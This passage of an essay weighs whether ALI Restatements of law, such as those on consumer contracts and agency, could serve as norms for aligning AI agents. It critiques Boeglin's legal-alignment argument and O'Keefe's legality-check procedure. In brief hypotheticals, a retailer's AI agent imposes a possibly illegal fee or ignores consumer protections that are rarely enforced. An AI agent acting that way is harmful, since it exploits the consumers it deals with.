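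The drafts on questions where courts disagreed are better evidence. If the model had been relying on memory, it would have tended toward the ALI's version every time, but its rule sometimes changed depending on which consideration Doyle put first. A human reporter chooses among the same options but publishes only one result.

A Restatement partly summarizes the law and partly reflects its drafters' choices about which rule to endorse. Those choices are a source of error if an AI system needs to predict what an Arizona court will do. A well-argued minority rule may work well for a system that only needs a sensible rule of conduct, but then the developer can't defend the rule by saying it is the law.

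Cullen O'Keefe, who advocates AI that follows the law, has sketched a procedure, reprinted by Boeglin, that could help with disputed rules. If an action is clearly illegal, the AI system doesn't take it. If the action may be illegal, the system impartially gives a human or AI counselor all the relevant information, gets an opinion on the likely legal consequences, and weighs those consequences against the benefit to the user. If neither applies, it goes ahead. The retailer's agent could treat its new fee as possibly illegal. The procedure works only if the system can tell which rules are disputed, and it can't tell that from the black letter alone.

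### Nobody elected the ALI

Boeglin argues that in a democracy, law has a better claim to political legitimacy than any competing set of rules for AI. He quotes John Nay, who argues in his 2023 article *Law Informs Code* that democracies already have a widely accepted way to draw out people's values, combine them and keep the result up to date. Boeglin considers law's claim to legitimacy strongest for statutes and applies it to common law only "to a certain extent."

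Restatements are a step further away, because the ALI, a private body that chooses its own members, decides how to condense what judges have said. A rule can draw on the courts' authority when the reporter follows most courts, but less so when the reporter prefers a minority rule. A section as novel as Thomas and Scalia thought § 39 was would rest only on the ALI's reputation. Scalia gave such a section no more weight than the recommendation of "any respected lawyer or scholar".

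The usual reply is that no Restatement binds anyone until a court adopts it. Judges consider its rules one case at a time, after hearing from both sides, and can reject them, as Arizona's supreme court did with the presumed duty of care that Iowa had accepted. This is a good defense of how courts use Restatements but a much weaker defense of training a model on one, because the model would apply every section everywhere, including sections that the local courts have rejected or never considered. A developer could address this by giving the model a record of which states have adopted which sections. The authority would then come from the state decisions, and the Restatement would serve as an index to them.

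Legislatures also provide a democratic check on the ALI, since they can overrule it. Legislators in several states rejected its Restatement on liability insurance, as Legal Newsline reported. But most Restatement sections never attract a legislature's attention, and that silence is weak evidence of approval. An override also leaves the Restatement's text unchanged, so a model trained on the insurance Restatement would have to learn about the rejections from another source.

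### Compared with a company's own rules

A developer that doesn't borrow its norms has to write them, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026. Boeglin mentions the original version as a precedent for drawing on international law, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A company that writes its own norms can tailor them to the situations where its model is used and revise them whenever it likes. It also decides for itself whose objections to take into account.

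The ALI's record on consumer contracts looks better by this measure than its critics might admit. Consumer groups and state officials from outside the institute read the drafts and criticized them publicly. Days before the 2019 vote, State attorneys general (2019) wrote to the members about consumers' "complete lack of bargaining power" over contract terms. Some corporate general counsels wanted the ALI to drop the project. The critics lost on § 2, but they won the new § 4 and a broader definition of "reasonable". This doesn't make the ALI democratic, but people with no control over the institute did change the text.

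The ALI also has less at stake than a developer. In the $450 purchase, the company behind the AI agent profits from a vague rule about loyalty, while the reporters who wrote § 8.01 did not. Restatements are probably most valuable to a developer on questions like this, where its interests conflict with its users'.

Boeglin makes a similar comparison when he answers the objection that law is flawed, unrepresentative even in democracies, and protective of those who already hold power. He replies that people should then reform the law for everyone, and that it isn't clear why AI should follow different rules in the meantime. Some set of norms has to guide AI, he argues, and he expects almost any alternative to law to have worse problems of workability and legitimacy. His reply doesn't address a Restatement that misreports the law, since legislators can't fix that by passing a better statute.

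### Where the books stop

Boeglin sees an advantage of legal alignment in that developers could tune a model to each country's law, though he is uneasy about countries whose law embraces discrimination. Restatements would be a poor starting point for such tuning because they restate American law. McCoy notes that many foreign legal systems presume certain terms in consumer contracts to be unfair and unenforceable. The Restatement's reporters could have taken this approach, but they let reasonable notice bring such terms into the contract and relied mainly on courts to strike down abusive ones afterwards. An AI agent that learned § 2 and then wrote the terms for a shop abroad could easily include clauses that the local courts would refuse to enforce.

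The ALI also works slowly. It recruited reporters for the consumer contracts Restatement in 2012 and published it in 2024. The Agency Restatement dates from 2006, long before chatbots could carry out tasks such as booking a hotel.

Copyright is another difficulty. Boeglin argues for legal alignment partly because law is easy for AI to learn, since statutes and decided cases provide a huge number of approved examples. Anyone may copy those, but the American Law Institute marked its 2019 draft of the *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* "All Rights Reserved". That notice doesn't settle whether a developer may train a model on the text, but a careful developer would want a license first.

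The Restatements' largest gap is in ethics. They deal mostly with private disputes, such as who must pay for an accident or whether a contract is binding. Boeglin concedes that even law as a whole is much clearer about what people must not do than about what they should do. For guidance on the latter, he turns to government spending, from which an AI system might infer that society values childhood education above adult education, or local sports teams above graffiti collectives. That seems a weak basis for ethics, since budgets also reflect lobbying and habit, and the Restatements don't cover government spending.

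Boeglin suggests that where the law gives no answer, an AI system could look for principles underlying the legal rules, switch to an ethical theory, or defer to a human. He relies on the third option to answer the objection that law is incomplete, arguing that nearly all AI systems will act as somebody's agent for the foreseeable future, so the principal's values can fill the gaps. The Agency Restatement fits this answer well. But it helps least when the principal wants something lawful but cruel, because § 8.09 requires the agent to obey lawful instructions.

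### Too many laws, and laws made for people

The objection that the law is too burdensome for AI to follow clearly applies less to Restatements than to the rest of the law. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and an AI system that checked them all before acting would never act. Boeglin replies that law can guide a system without governing its every action. The system could focus on serious risks of breaking laws that are regularly enforced and carry meaningful sanctions. A Restatement makes this easier because it reduces thousands of decisions to a few hundred sections.

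But regular enforcement is a poor test of which rules matter. McCoy points out that most consumers can't afford to sue and arbitration clauses keep many others out of court. Consumers therefore seldom get to use the rule against unconscionable (grossly unfair) terms, and a retailer's AI agent that followed Boeglin's advice literally could decide to ignore that rule. Rules that victims can't enforce arguably deserve more attention from a system meant to behave well.

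The remaining objection, which Boeglin takes more seriously than the others, is that lawmakers designed law for human beings. He cites Julie Cohen, a critic of proposals to treat data companies as fiduciaries, who argues that a fiduciary relationship depends on two people being able to understand each other's desires and needs. Boeglin concedes that some legal concepts may fit AI badly, but returns to his distinction between owing a fiduciary duty and imitating a fiduciary.

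The final Restatement on consumer contracts can be awkward to apply to AI. It judges what is reasonable partly by how consumers ordinarily behave, and they don't read the terms. An AI shopping agent can read all of them in seconds. If it does, it is unclear whether its user has had notice of a harsh clause on page 40, and whether the user can still argue that no reasonable consumer would have expected it.
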